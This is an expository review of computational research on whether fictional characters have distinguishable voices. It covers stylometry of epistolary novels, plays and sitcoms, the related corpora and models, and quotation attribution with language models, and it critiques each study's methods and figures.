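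Lovelace also forges three letters in the novel, two as Clarissa and one as Anna. The program attributed none of them to Lovelace or to the woman he was imitating. Pearl and colleagues infer that Richardson successfully hid Lovelace's style and that Lovelace's imitation fell short, perhaps because Richardson intended it to. Three letters are too few to support this when the program makes so many errors. It misses 45% of Lovelace's genuine letters, so if its errors are independent, it would miss all three forgeries about one time in eleven even if he hadn't disguised his style. By the same reasoning, it would fail to recognise any of three genuine letters, two by Clarissa and one by Anna, about 15% of the time.

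### Features that authors change and features they leave alone

The classifier's weights show which habits made the four writers recognisable. Lovelace uses far more present participles and infinitives than the others, and fewer titles such as "Sir" and "Madam". Clarissa uses more contractions and first-person pronouns. Belford uses more colons and parentheses, and Anna uses more dashes, endearments and "you".

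Nine features were among the most important for at least two of the four: the frequencies of verbs, clauses, sentence fragments, phrases with words like "when" and "why", endearments, titles, punctuation and function words, and the average word length. Only one, the total share of function words, is the kind of feature that authorship studies usually rely on. Pearl and colleagues suggest that Richardson changed the features he could consciously notice and left the rest alone. A novelist can easily decide that Anna will use a lot of dashes and call Clarissa "my dear", but would find it hard to plan how often she says "of". If they are right, the habits that separate characters are largely different from those that identify their author, which would explain how characters can differ and still group by author.

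This conclusion depends partly on how they classified the features. They put pronouns with the content words, so Clarissa's "I" and Anna's "you" don't count as function words, though Burrows included personal pronouns in his list of thirty words for Austen. They also counted most function words only in groups. If Lovelace preferred "but" and Clarissa preferred "because", their totals for conjunctions could still be the same. The method would therefore have missed many of the differences Burrows found between Lydia Bennet and Mr Collins, and its results don't contradict his.

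Some of the features may reflect the letters' recipient rather than the character writing them. Anna writes mostly to her closest friend, so she has more reason than Belford to use endearments and "you".

Dinu and Uban made a more direct comparison, using Pierre Choderlos de Laclos's *Les Liaisons dangereuses* (1782) in the original French. The novel has 175 letters, averaging about 800 words, and they kept the seven characters who wrote at least two. They removed the first line of each letter, which often named the writer and recipient. To classify a letter, they trained the program on the same number of other letters from each character, limited to the number the least frequent writer had written. With seven writers, random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

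The classifier identified the writer of 72.1% of the letters from content words, 46.6% from stopwords (mainly function words), and 48.5% from sequences of three letters or other symbols. This is the opposite of what one would expect from authorship research, but content words have an unfair advantage. The most useful ones included the names Danceny and Merteuil, "maman", and the French words for "harp" and "key". Dinu and Uban acknowledge that their classifier may have captured topics instead of style.

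Using stopwords, the program was still more than three times as accurate as guessing, even though it had only short letters to learn from. Laclos's use of these words must therefore differ somewhat between characters, whether deliberately or because of what each character was doing. Accuracy also differed greatly between characters. Even with content words, the program recognised 95.8% of the letters by Cécile, an innocent young girl, but only 50% of those by the Vicomte de Valmont, whom it most often confused with the Marquise de Merteuil, his accomplice and main correspondent. Valmont writes to more characters than almost anyone else does, and much of what he writes is meant to deceive them. His letters may be hard to recognise because Laclos successfully portrayed a seducer who adapts his style to his target.

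The blog post on *Clarissa* concluded that voice is most discernible in function words, the opposite of what Pearl and colleagues concluded. Its program grouped letters better by their 500 most common words than by the words' meanings, scoring 0.357 against 0.192 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grouping by parts of speech did no better than chance. But the 500 most common words in a novel include many ordinary nouns and verbs, so this result doesn't isolate function words either. The same is true of Hoover's lists of 300 to 700 words.

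Pearl and colleagues propose a more conclusive test. If authors don't vary some features of their writing from character to character, characters by two different authors should differ on those features as much as the authors themselves do. Within one novel, such features should differ no more between Lovelace and Anna than between two equally long batches of Lovelace's letters.

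## Plays scored for how distinct their characters sound

Because plays name their speakers, a program can score many playwrights' casts in the same way. In *Are Fictional Voices Distinguishable?*, Vishnubhotla, Hammond and Hirst (2019) scored how distinct the characters sound in 63 plays from 1880 to 1920, 29 of them by George Bernard Shaw. The rest were by Oscar Wilde, Somerset Maugham, Arthur Wing Pinero, Sydney Grundy, the American poet Cale Young Rice, and the German playwright Hermann Sudermann, in translation. They would have preferred to study novels, because their question came from Bakhtin's theory of dialogism, but programs couldn't yet identify the speakers in a novel reliably enough.

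The program had to name the character who spoke a given line. The researchers first masked all proper nouns, because names give clues about who is or isn't speaking. They then measured ordinary features of style, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, the share of function words, short sequences of words or parts of speech, and the grammatical links between words. The program's average F1 with these features was .342, compared with .133 for random guessing in proportion to how much each character says.

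### The SAGE model

The researchers got much better scores with SAGE, the sparse additive generative model. Eisenstein, Ahmed and Xing (2011), in *Sparse Additive Generative Models of Text*, designed it so that a program would not have to relearn how common "the" and "of" are for every category of text. Applied to a play, SAGE starts from the whole cast's vocabulary and records only how each character departs from it:

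P(w | k) = exp(m_w + η_kw) / Σ_v exp(m_v + η_kv)

P(w | k) is the probability that character k's next word is w. The background term m_w is the logarithm of the word's average frequency across the cast, and η_kw is character k's deviation from it. The sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose "sir" makes up 0.2% of the dialogue in a play, and the butler's deviation for that word is 2. Since exp(2) is about 7.4, "sir" makes up about 1.5% of the butler's words, apart from a small correction for the sum. If the deviation is 0, he says "sir" about as often as everyone else.

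Like the classifier for *Clarissa*, the model is sparse, meaning that it sets most deviations to zero. This helps when there isn't much text. Most characters in a play say little, so a model that gave weight to every rare word would learn many chance word choices. When Eisenstein and colleagues used SAGE to sort messages from online discussion groups, more than 98% of the deviations were zero with the smallest training sets, and SAGE beat the standard model by more than ten percentage points.

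Vishnubhotla and colleagues represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from Wikipedia so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. They then averaged the vectors of all the words in a line, weighting each word by its SAGE deviation, and trained a classifier on the averages.

| Playwright | Plays | F1 from guessing | F1, ordinary features | F1, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
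| Maugham | 8 | .137 | .318 | .662 |
| Wilde | 6 | .116 | .376 | .641 |
| Shaw | 29 | .153 | .400 | .635 |
| Sudermann | 5 | .084 | .253 | .538 |
| Grundy | 4 | .107 | .283 | .517 |
| Pinero | 5 | .090 | .272 | .458 |
| Rice | 6 | .151 | .234 | .181 |
| Average, weighted by plays | 63 | .133 | .342 | .561 |

I'd be wary of reading the whole rise from .342 to .561 as voice.

SAGE gives each word a different weight for each character, so choosing the weights requires knowing the speaker, which is what the program has to guess. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this, or whether they learned the weights from the training lines alone. If the test lines helped to set the weights, .561 is too high.

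### Shaw's cockneys and Rice's poets

Both methods rank Shaw, Wilde and Maugham in the top three places and Rice last. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that more canonical, and perhaps more talented, writers may be better at giving characters distinct voices, though they say a firm conclusion would need a larger sample than these seven playwrights. The seven also wrote different kinds of plays. Rice wrote verse dramas, in which a whole cast may share an elevated style. The researchers point out that comedies tend to bring together characters of different classes who speak different dialects.

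One of the paper's reviewers interpreted the ranking the opposite way, suggesting that Rice's characters might be too rich and diverse for a program to classify, while Shaw's and Wilde's might be exaggerated types that even a simple program can recognise. This is close to Bakhtin's view that strongly marked speech turns a character into a finished object. Longer samples would help to decide between the two readings. A program given fifty lines at a time should begin to tell Rice's characters apart if they are varied but different from one another, and if it still fails, they probably sound alike.

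The words with the largest SAGE weights support the reviewer's view, at least for some of Shaw's characters. Servants and butlers were easy to recognise from "sir", "yes" and "please", even though they have few lines. In *Pygmalion*, the Flower Girl, Eliza Doolittle, stood out through "ow", "ah", "oo" and similar sounds. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that such dialect features seem to be the most popular way of creating a unique voice. These features are also easy to remove, and in the play a professor of phonetics teaches Eliza to stop making those sounds.

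The study contrasts its results with those of Andrew Piper, who argued in *Enumerations* (2018) that the words novelists use to describe characters are relatively uniform within and across novels. Both findings can be true, because a single narrator usually describes the whole cast, and those descriptions could be uniform even if the characters talk very differently.

### Casts mixed from several plays

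Vishnubhotla and colleagues also built artificial casts of seven characters, some drawn from different plays by one playwright and others from plays by several playwrights. They expected the characters in these casts to be easier to tell apart than those in real casts, because characters from different plays discuss different things and playwrights have their own styles. With SAGE, the average F1 was .561 for real casts, .540 for casts from one playwright's plays and .605 for casts from several playwrights.

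The fall from .561 to .540 seems to come from the averaging. The figure for real plays weights each playwright by number of plays, so Shaw accounts for almost half of it. The .540 matches a plain average of the seven playwrights' scores, as it would if each had the same number of mixed casts. The plain average for real plays is .519, so on that measure mixing characters from different plays by the same playwright raised the score by about .02. But the score from guessing also rose, from .120 to .165, probably because many real casts have more than seven characters. Using plain averages, both real and mixed casts score about 45% of the way from guessing to perfect.

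Mixing several playwrights raised F1 by another .065, though even that may overstate what authorship adds. If the researchers drew characters in proportion to each playwright's number of plays, nearly half the characters would be Shaw's, and the mixed score should be compared with a similarly weighted average of the single-playwright scores. That average is .577, which would leave a gain of only .028.

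The result shows only that knowing the author would help little in recognising a single line. Authorial style could still be strong. The program sees one line at a time, which is too little text to show an author's slight shifts in common words, and SAGE picks out the words that make a character unusual within the cast.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues call the result hard to interpret because too many things vary when they draw a cast at random from different plays. A playwright might contrast a butler with a lord, while a random draw might produce two butlers. Mixing characters therefore adds differences in subject matter but may remove contrasts the playwright planned, and the two effects could cancel out.

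The same test with ordinary features can't settle the matter, because its results seem to contain an error. Shaw's score rises from .400 to .573 in the artificial casts, but the other six playwrights' scores match their scores for real plays to three decimal places. The scores from guessing did change, so the casts must have been different. Six such matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone may have copied the wrong column.

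### Each character against the rest of the cast

Šeļa and colleagues wanted a score they could compare across languages and centuries without training a classifier. They measured how far each character's speech differs from everything the other characters in the same play say. They scored 3,301 characters from 2,324 works. Of these characters, 1,744 are from French drama, 1,182 from German, 248 from Russian and 127 from Shakespeare. They included only characters who speak at least 2,000 words, which excluded about nine tenths of the characters in the collections.

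The researchers counted 3-grams, sequences of three letters or other symbols, instead of words. The word "brave" contains "bra", "rav" and "ave". A character's lines contain roughly five times as many 3-grams as words, so the counts are less erratic, and they reflect accents and grammatical endings. They also reflect topic, which the researchers deliberately left in.

The score is an energy distance. *Multivariate two-sample test statistics based on data depth* (2023) gives the general formula:

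D² = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

X and X′ are independent random draws from one group, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the other. ‖X − Y‖ is the distance between two draws, and E is the average over all possible draws. The formula doubles the average distance between the groups and subtracts the average distance within each group. The name comes from physics. *Two-Sample Testing with Missing Data via Energy Distance* (2025) explains that the corresponding quantity there is the interaction energy between two systems beyond what each contributes internally.

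In an invented example, two samples of the Captain's speech score 2 and 4 on some feature, and two of the Widow's score 6 and 8. The distances between the Captain's samples and the Widow's are 4, 6, 2 and 4, which average 4. Two random draws from the Captain's samples are equally likely to be the same sample or 2 apart, so their average distance is 1, and the same is true for the Widow. D² is then 2 × 4 − 1 − 1 = 6. If the Widow's samples also scored 2 and 4, D² would be 0. The formula partly accounts for how much each speaker varies, which Burrows's Delta doesn't.

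Šeļa and colleagues used a bootstrap to apply this to a play. Their program repeatedly draws random samples from a character's 3-grams and from those of the rest of the cast, allowing the same 3-gram to be drawn more than once. It calculates the distance between each pair of samples and takes the median as the character's distinctiveness. It also compares samples from the same character, to show how much distance the random sampling creates.

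Most scores were around 0.20 in all four collections, with no clear trend by date of the play. This doesn't fit well with Wellek and Warren's view that strongly individual voices are a modern practice, although a dialect joke in an old play can score as highly as a subtle modern portrait.

### Catchphrases and unmasking

A high score can come from a few conspicuous words or from differences throughout a character's lines. Authorship researchers distinguish these cases with a technique called unmasking. They train a classifier to tell two sets of texts apart, then repeatedly remove the most useful features and retrain it, measuring how quickly its accuracy falls. Words like "dragons" and "magic" make it easy to tell a fantasy novel from a historical novel by the same author, but accuracy soon falls once those words are removed. If the novels are by different authors, the classifier can still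 use other differences between them.

A single character's part is too short for unmasking, so Šeļa and colleagues devised a substitute as a second measure of distinctiveness. They scored how strongly each character prefers each word compared with the rest of the cast, plotted the scores of the character's top hundred words in rank order, and measured the area under the curve. If a character's catchphrase scores 20 and the other 99 words score 1 each, the area is roughly 119. If another character speaks in dialect and all hundred words score 3, it is 300. Many moderately distinctive words can therefore produce a larger area than one very distinctive word. Unlike unmasking, this measure doesn't test whether the character could still be recognised without the top words.

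The most distinctive Shakespearean character by both measures is Captain Fluellen in *Henry V*, who has a comic Welsh accent. Shakespeare writes some of Fluellen's b's as "p" and some of his d's as "t", so Fluellen tells the king about a "prave pattle" in France. Changing two letters alters four of the ten 3-grams in "brave battle", counting the space as a symbol, and makes both words look like words nobody else in the play uses.

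Shakespeare doesn't respell Fluellen's consonants consistently. The two speeches that Šeļa and colleagues quote contain ten words that would normally begin with "b" or "d". He respells only four, "Plack", "prave", "pattle" and "Tavy's", and leaves "badge", "believe", "did" and "day" alone. Fluellen's part has other peculiarities, such as "your majesties is remembered of it", and when Craig and Greatley-Hirsch compared 666 parts by their function words, his was also the most unusual. Recalculating his score with the standard consonants restored would show how much of his distinctiveness depends on spelling.

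Many of the other high scorers also speak dialect. In Gerhart Hauptmann's *Die Ratten*, John says "det" and "ick" for "das" and "ich". Nikita, in Tolstoy's *The Power of Darkness*, has a heavily stylised regional accent. The French character with the highest keyword score is Gareau, a peasant in Cyrano de Bergerac's *Le Pédant joué*. According to his editor, Cyrano invented the dialect, and its spelling differs considerably between the manuscript and the 1654 edition. Gareau's score therefore depends on which text the researchers use.

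Spelling can raise a character's distinctiveness score even though an audience couldn't hear the difference. Emerike, a character by Johanna von Weißenthurn, scores highly partly because of old spellings such as "zwey", which is pronounced the same as "zwei".

Dialect makes a character distinctive only if the other characters don't share it. As Šeļa and colleagues point out, an English character would stand out in a play where everyone else spoke Welsh. A writer can also give a character a high score with a few respellings, without deciding anything about how that character thinks or builds a sentence.

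*RoleLLM* (2023), which presents a dataset for training language models to play roles, deliberately sought characters with such markers. Its prompt for choosing film and television characters asks for people whom others could recognise from their words alone, and adds that it would be "even better if this person has a catchphrase" or talks strangely. These are the easiest cases, so a model that imitates these characters well has succeeded only with those.

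### Small parts, leading parts and women's parts

Smaller parts scored as more distinctive in every collection. Šeļa and colleagues argue that the effect is partly real, because lead characters set a play's dominant style and may share more of the author's own voice, while minor characters include foreigners, country people and members of particular trades. In French plays the trend reverses when one character has more than half the dialogue, because little is left to compare it with.

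Chance must also contribute, since a short part contains accidental repetitions that resampling duplicates. Comparing a character with themselves doesn't reveal this, because both samples come from the same part and share its repetitions. A better check would be to take 2,000 words from Hamlet's part and score them as if they were a minor character's. If the score rose to the level of the small parts, much of their distinctiveness would be due to their length.

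Women's parts scored as more distinctive than men's in all four collections. Women tend to have smaller parts, so the researchers used a regression to separate the two effects. Written out, it is roughly:

log D = a + gF + bS + cS² + u

D is the character's distinctiveness, F is 1 for women and 0 for men, and S is the character's share of the dialogue. The squared term allows for the reversal among very large parts, and u is an adjustment for each play. a, g, b and c can differ between the four collections. At the median share of dialogue, 20.9%, women scored higher than men by .009 (± .003) in French, .017 (± .003) in German, .023 (± .009) in Russian and .012 (± .008) in Shakespeare. Typical scores are around 0.20, so these differences are about 4% to 12%.

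Part of the difference could be grammatical. Like Russian, French marks the speaker's sex in some word endings. The words French women use more than men include "heureuse" and "obligée", the feminine forms of "happy" and "obliged". But German and English rarely mark the speaker's sex this way, and the difference is larger in German than in French.

The vocabulary suggests another explanation. Shakespeare's women say "husband", "love", "I" and "me" more often, and his men say "the", "of", "king" and "sword". Šeļa and colleagues conclude that playwrights tended to confine women to family, romance and direct conversation. They warn that genre, class and period could all affect the result, since comedies give women larger roles and country people more to say. The researchers didn't have the information to separate these influences.

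Women will also seem distinctive if men speak most of the lines, because the rest of the cast will then mostly sound like men. This would happen even if women varied among themselves as much as men do. For the same reason, men should score higher in plays where women speak most of the lines. The keyword curve didn't show the difference between men and women, which the researchers attribute to its lower sensitivity.

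### Shakespeare's characters, ten lines at a time

In *A Computational Analysis of the Voices of Shakespeare's Characters*, Dinu and Uban (2023) trained classifiers to tell fifty of Shakespeare's characters apart. They split each character's part into groups of ten lines and trained on 80% of the groups. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. A classifier using function words was right 6% of the time, one using content words 30%, and a small neural network using all the words 50%.

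Dinu and Uban infer that the characters may differ mostly in what they talk about, and less in style. But ten lines of verse contain only about 80 words. A word as common as "but", at 0.8% of the text, would appear less than once on average, so function words had little chance of telling the characters apart. The content words also apparently included names, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues had masked. Names can reveal which play a character is in, since one who keeps mentioning Desdemona is probably in *Othello*.

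They therefore checked whether the program was recognising plays rather than characters. Using content words, it picked the right play out of 32 39% of the time. Within the four plays that had at least three characters in the study, it identified the speaker 58.5% of the time, against about 30% for guessing, so it had also learned something about the characters.

The neural network's 50% accuracy is harder to believe. Naming the right character almost always means naming the right play, so the network should have identified the play at least half the time. But when Dinu and Uban trained the same kind of network to name the play directly, it was right only 20% of the time. That training may have gone badly, but 30% is the safer figure until someone explains the gap.

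In a further test with the twelve characters from those four plays, the program got 87 of 198 samples right. It correctly identified 20 of Iago's 28 samples and 18 of Othello's 24, but only one of eleven each for Pandarus and Octavius Caesar. Of its 111 errors, 35 (32%) named another character from the right play. The figure would have been 18% if the errors had been spread evenly over the other eleven characters, so the play still influenced its guesses.

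### *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*

Television comedy is a different test because a staff of writers shares the same characters for years. Ribeiro, Coheur and Carvalho (2025), in *Speaker Fuzzy Fingerprints*, trained the language model RoBERTa to name the speakers in *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Given a single line from *Friends*, about ten words on average, it chose between the six main characters and "other", and was right 27.1% of the time. It was tested on a season it had not trained on, so the characters must have kept some habits of speech or favourite subjects from season to season.

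Accuracy was 32.3% for *The Big Bang Theory*, but this doesn't show that its characters are more distinct than those in *Friends*. The average F1, counting every character equally regardless of the size of the part, is .236, compared with .267 for *Friends*. The researchers also split *The Big Bang Theory* at random instead of by season, which made training and test lines more likely to come from the same story.

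Accuracy rose to 70.6% for *Friends* and 67.7% for *The Big Bang Theory* when the program also saw the five preceding speeches with their speakers' names. In *Friends*, one preceding speech raised accuracy from 27.1% to 37.4%, a second raised it to 68.1%, and further speeches added very little. Without the names, accuracy was only 40.7%. This pattern suggests that the program relied on turn-taking, since in a conversation between two people, the person who spoke two speeches ago is usually the one speaking now. Ribeiro and colleagues instead take the gain as a sign that the names help the model learn each character's way of talking.

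In one of the paper's examples, Joey mentions his T-shirt, Rachel asks to see it, and the program correctly gives the next line, "Yeah. Sure.", to Joey. A program that ignored the words and always picked the speaker from two speeches earlier would also have been right. Its score over the whole season would show how much of the 70.6% has anything to do with voice.

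## Twenty-eight novels: many lines against a single line

Novels often leave readers to work out who is speaking. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the narrator attributes the first line of dialogue to "his lady" and doesn't use the name Mrs Bennet until the second chapter. To label the speaker of that line, a program has to infer that "his lady" is Mr Bennet's wife and the Mrs Bennet of later chapters.

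This is why the large studies of character voice began with plays. Hand-labelled novels were scarce, and the labels weren't always good. *A Stylometric Investigation of Character Voices in Literary Fiction* (Vishnubhotla, 2019) reports that 57.8% of the quotations in one early collection had no speaker label or had one that didn't identify a character. A more reliable collection covered only three novels. Labelling the speakers automatically would have caused a different problem, because if a program assigns lines partly by their vocabulary, the characters will seem more distinct than they are.

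*The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus* (Vishnubhotla, Hammond and Hirst, 2022) eased the shortage with 22 complete novels containing 35,978 labelled quotations, about ten times as many as any earlier collection. Two literature students labelled each novel separately, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. They recorded the speaker, the listeners, the characters the speaker mentions, and how the narrator identifies the speaker. Six more novels followed in 2023, bringing the total to 28 novels by 21 authors, mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

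The corpus divides quotations into three types. In explicit quotations, the narrator names the speaker, as in "replied Elizabeth". In anaphoric ones, the narrator uses a pronoun or a description, as in "he soon afterwards added". In implicit ones, the narrator says nothing about who is speaking. Each type makes up roughly a third of the quotations in the first 22 novels, but the proportions vary a lot between books. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 84% of quotations are explicit, compared with 12% in Dostoevsky's *The Gambler*.

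### Matching one chapter to the rest of the book

*Distinguishing Fictional Voices* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2024) used the 28 novels to test whether a character's lines in one chapter are enough to recognise the same character elsewhere in the book. A pretrained language model turned each quotation into a vector. The researchers combined the vectors of a character's quotations in one chapter into a single query vector. They then combined each character's vectors from all the other chapters into one target vector, and ranked the targets by how closely their direction matched the query's.

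AUC is the probability that the character's own target is closer to the query than a randomly chosen other character's. The researchers left out characters with fewer than ten quotations in the book and built queries only from chapters where the character had at least five. This gave 1,606 queries, averaging 21 quotations each, with about eleven candidate characters per query. The candidates for each query have the same author, so authorial style can't distinguish them.

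In a second test, they replaced the targets with individual quotations from the other chapters. AUC is then the probability that a random line by the character is closer to the query than a random line by someone else. They compared four models, with these results in per cent:

| Model | What its training taught it to recognise | AUC, matching characters | AUC, matching single quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
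| LUAR | Texts by the same Reddit user, from style and content | 81.6 | 53.6 |
| Sentence-BERT | Sentences with similar meanings | 67.3 | 55.1 |
| STEL | Posts by the same Reddit user, with topic held constant | 58.1 | 52.8 |
| Emotion classifier | 28 emotions | 56.0 | 51.7 |

LUAR was good at matching characters, but no model did much better than chance on single quotations. The model of meaning scored best on single lines, ahead of both models trained to recognise writers.

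LUAR's score for matching characters ranged from 68 to 91 across the novels. Michel and colleagues wonder whether some authors or genres produce more memorable voices but leave the question open. Chance must account for some of the range, since each novel has only 57 queries on average, and many come from the same few characters.

Scores also differed greatly between major characters, who have at least 100 quotations, and intermediate ones, who have fewer. LUAR scored 91.2 on major characters but only 63.0 on intermediate ones, while Sentence-BERT scored 62.9 on major characters and 75.6 on intermediate ones. Michel and colleagues suggest that novelists give their main characters more distinctive styles. In plays, however, Šeļa and colleagues found that smaller parts were more distinctive, which agrees better with the Sentence-BERT result. A minor character may keep to one subject, as the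 gravedigger in *Hamlet* does, and a model of meaning such as Sentence-BERT can detect that.

LUAR's advantage with major characters may have more to do with how much text it gets, since they have more lines in both the query and the target. LUAR might even match characters by how many quotations they have, if the number it combines affects the resulting vector. The researchers could rule this out by giving every target the same number of quotations.

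Each query contained between one and fifty of a character's quotations from the first half of a novel and was matched against quotations from the second half. LUAR improved with every increase in query size. STEL stopped improving at twenty quotations, and Sentence-BERT barely changed between five and twenty but improved after that. In the test on single lines, every model except Sentence-BERT levelled off at ten or twenty quotations.

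### How weak lines add up

The AUCs of 81.6 for characters and 55.1 for single lines come from different models, but both can be right because small differences add up over many lines.

An idealised calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that every line gets a score for its similarity to the query. The scores of the character's own lines and those of other people's lines follow two normal curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart. Then:

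AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. An AUC of 55.1% corresponds to a d of 0.18, so the two curves almost coincide. About 43% of the character's own lines would score below the average line by someone else.

If we now average the scores of n independent lines by the same unknown speaker, the distance between the two averages stays the same, but the chance variation shrinks by the square root of n:

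dₙ = √n × d

With 20 lines, the separation is 0.81 standard deviations and the AUC is about 72%. With 50 lines of the same voice, the separation rises to 1.28 standard deviations and the AUC to about 82%.

Real lines don't combine as neatly as the formula assumes. The targets in the study averaged about 100 quotations each, for which the formula predicts an AUC of 90% with Sentence-BERT, but the measured AUC was only 67.3%. For LUAR, which starts from 53.6%, the formula predicts 82%, almost exactly the measured figure. This agreement is partly luck, because LUAR doesn't simply average the quotations and the targets varied greatly in size.

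Sentence-BERT probably falls short for two reasons. Neighbouring lines in a conversation share a subject, so twenty of them contain less information than twenty independent lines would. Some characters also resemble each other. If Jane Bennet's lines are on average as close to Elizabeth's query as Elizabeth's own are, averaging over more lines will remove chance variation but won't separate the sisters.

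The length of the unknown sample also matters with real speakers. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could tell from podcast transcripts if two samples came from the same person. Shortening the unknown sample to 50 words reduced performance most for the most accurate programs, and extensive reference text from the known speaker didn't make up for it. The levelling off in the novels follows the same pattern, in that a program given many of Elizabeth's lines can still fail to recognise her from one as short as "Yes, certainly."

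### Voice or subject matter

LUAR's 81.6 reflects more than character voice. Its training rewarded any resemblance between texts by the same person, including a shared interest in football or cooking. A novel's other chapters are unlikely to repeat the scene a query comes from, but characters return to the same subjects. A detective talks about clues in every chapter, and a mother keeps mentioning her daughters. The quotations apparently also included characters' names.

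STEL was supposed to avoid this problem, because its training compared posts on similar topics. Taken at face value, its score of 58.1 would suggest that little of the difference between the voices remains once topic is removed.

Michel and colleagues reasonably suggest that STEL did poorly because it learned the wrong kind of style. An earlier analysis had found that it mainly responded to punctuation, capital letters and the spelling of contractions. Reddit users differ in whether they write "dont" or "don't", but a publisher applies the same conventions to every character in a novel. STEL's poor result is therefore little evidence of whether characters differ in sentence structure or their use of common words.

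The comparison with Sentence-BERT also leaves open whether LUAR relies on style or topic. LUAR's 14-point lead might come from style, but LUAR was trained to recognise people, while Sentence-BERT was trained only to compare meanings, so LUAR could be better at detecting which topics are typical of a person.

The podcast study is a stricter test of LUAR, though on real speech. Tsaprazlis and colleagues measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a program wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. Chance is 0.5. LUAR's rate was 0.378 across all the comparisons. It rose to 0.452 when both samples always came from the same episode, whether or not they had the same speaker. The model that Michel and colleagues call STEL reached 0.492, close to chance. LUAR evidently relies heavily on subject matter when that cue is available.

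Two large language models did better under the same conditions, with error rates of 0.322 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.345 for GPT-5-mini. The transcripts therefore still contained differences between people in the same conversation, though these needn't all be differences in voice, since a podcast host asks more questions than a guest. Tsaprazlis and colleagues acknowledge that other contextual cues may remain. The 2024 figures for novels show what a few older models could detect, and a stronger model might find differences between characters that LUAR and STEL missed.

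### Training on plays instead of Reddit

Plays should be a better source than Reddit for learning about fictional voices. Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Quotation Attribution with Fictional Character Embeddings*, started with 499 English plays from the fifteenth to the twentieth century and trained two new versions of LUAR on those they could parse. One learned to tell apart characters within a scene, and the other within a whole play. Training within a scene encourages the model to use style, because characters in the same scene usually discuss the same thing.

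The scene version reached an AUC of 82.3 on scenes from plays it hadn't trained on, compared with 72.0 for Sentence-BERT and 68.6 for the Reddit version of LUAR. This is better evidence of voice than the earlier 81.6, but the model could still match lines using clues other than voice. The researchers randomly split each character's lines in a scene into a query and a target. A messenger describing a battle would mention it in both halves, a servant would say "sir" in both, and no character would address themselves by name in either.

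For the tests on the novels, the researchers built the queries only from explicit quotations, so the results should be compared with a slightly different baseline. The Reddit version scored 81.1 for matching characters. The scene version scored about the same, 81.3, even though it had learned from only about 5,000 dramatic characters. The version trained on whole plays scored 86.5, but some of its advantage may come from using differences in topic as well as style.

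Single quotations remained difficult. The best score rose from 54.4 to 58.9, this time with the scene version. In the idealised calculation, that is a separation of 0.32 standard deviations, and the character's own line would still score lower than somebody else's about four times in ten.

### Naming the speaker

The same group wanted to know how characters talk partly because it could help with quotation attribution, the task of naming the speaker of each quotation. Researchers need to do this before they can study dialogue in thousands of unlabelled novels. A program can identify the speaker from the quotation's wording, the context around it, or both.

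In early work, Vishnubhotla trained a classifier on the explicit quotations in three works of fiction, then used it to identify the speakers of the remaining quotations from their wording alone. It was right 77% of the time, about as often as the best context-based system, but only when characters with few explicit quotations were excluded.

A related classifier did less well on the 22 novels of the new corpus. It was 48% accurate on *Pride and Prejudice*, compared with 70% for the earlier one, although the two used different features and the later test included more of the minor speakers. Overall, it identified the speakers of 67% of anaphoric quotations and 54% of implicit ones, while two context-based programs scored between 41% and 48%. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues also gave the classifier the hand-labelled mentions of characters inside each quotation and the narrator's phrase outside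 it, such as "she said", which rules out the male characters regardless of voice.

Context-based systems have improved a great deal since then. These results are for the first 22 novels, with separate books for training and testing:

| System | All quotations | Implicit quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Improved BookNLP, 2024 | 78.5% | 66.4% |
| The same, with vectors for characters' voices | 80.2% | 69.6% |
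| Llama-3 8b | 89.8% | 81.8% |
| ModernBERT, attributing quotations jointly, 2026 | 94.5% | 89.3% |

BookNLP, a widely used program for analysing books, looks near a quotation for a name, noun or pronoun that refers to the speaker. It hides the quoted words, so the first row gives the accuracy from nearby context alone. In their drama study, Michel and colleagues added the vectors they had built from each character's explicit quotations, along with a vector for the line being attributed. This raised accuracy on anaphoric and implicit quotations combined from 68.9% to 71.2%.

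The voice vectors' gain of 2.3 points closed almost a quarter of the gap between BookNLP's score and the best possible score. That maximum was 79.1%, because for the other 20.9% of these quotations, no mention of the speaker fell within the stretch of text that BookNLP examined. Vectors from Sentence-BERT closed about half as much of the gap, so some of the benefit may come from what the characters talk about.

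Reading more context helped far more. *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama-3 8b, a small language model by current standards, passages of about 4,000 tokens with numbered quotations and a list of the characters. The model named the right speaker 90.6% of the time. A later study that repeated the test with the splits used in the table got 89.8%.

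Llama-3's training data probably included many of these classics, so it might have memorized who says what. To check, the researchers replaced the speaker's name in a passage with one that doesn't occur in the book and asked the model who was speaking. If it gave the original name, it was relying on memory. Its accuracy on a novel in the main test barely correlated with how often it gave the original name (0.09), but correlated more strongly with how often it gave the replacement (0.52). Llama-3 also scored 97.9% on a novel published after its training data ended, which memory can't explain. That novel was evidently easy, though, since BookNLP scored 98.5% on it.

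The most accurate of these systems is smaller and much faster. Michel, Attali and Epure (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, trained the language model ModernBERT to attribute all the quotations in a 2,000-token passage together. Much of its success comes from following references to people. On 1,000-token passages, accuracy was 85.0% when the system could choose only among names and 93.5% when it could also choose pronouns and descriptions such as "her mother", a gain of 8.5 points. By comparison, voice vectors had added 1.7 points to BookNLP's overall score.

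*GraphLit* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2026) compares voice and context more directly. The researchers gave a simpler ModernBERT system one of two kinds of extra information about each character. With vectors of the character's voice from the scene version of LUAR, the system was right 83.7% of the time. With vectors that summarised the passages where the character appears, it was right 86.5% of the time, or 86.1% when it had only one such vector per character. Those passages contain dialogue as well as narration, so the second kind of vector may include some voice too.

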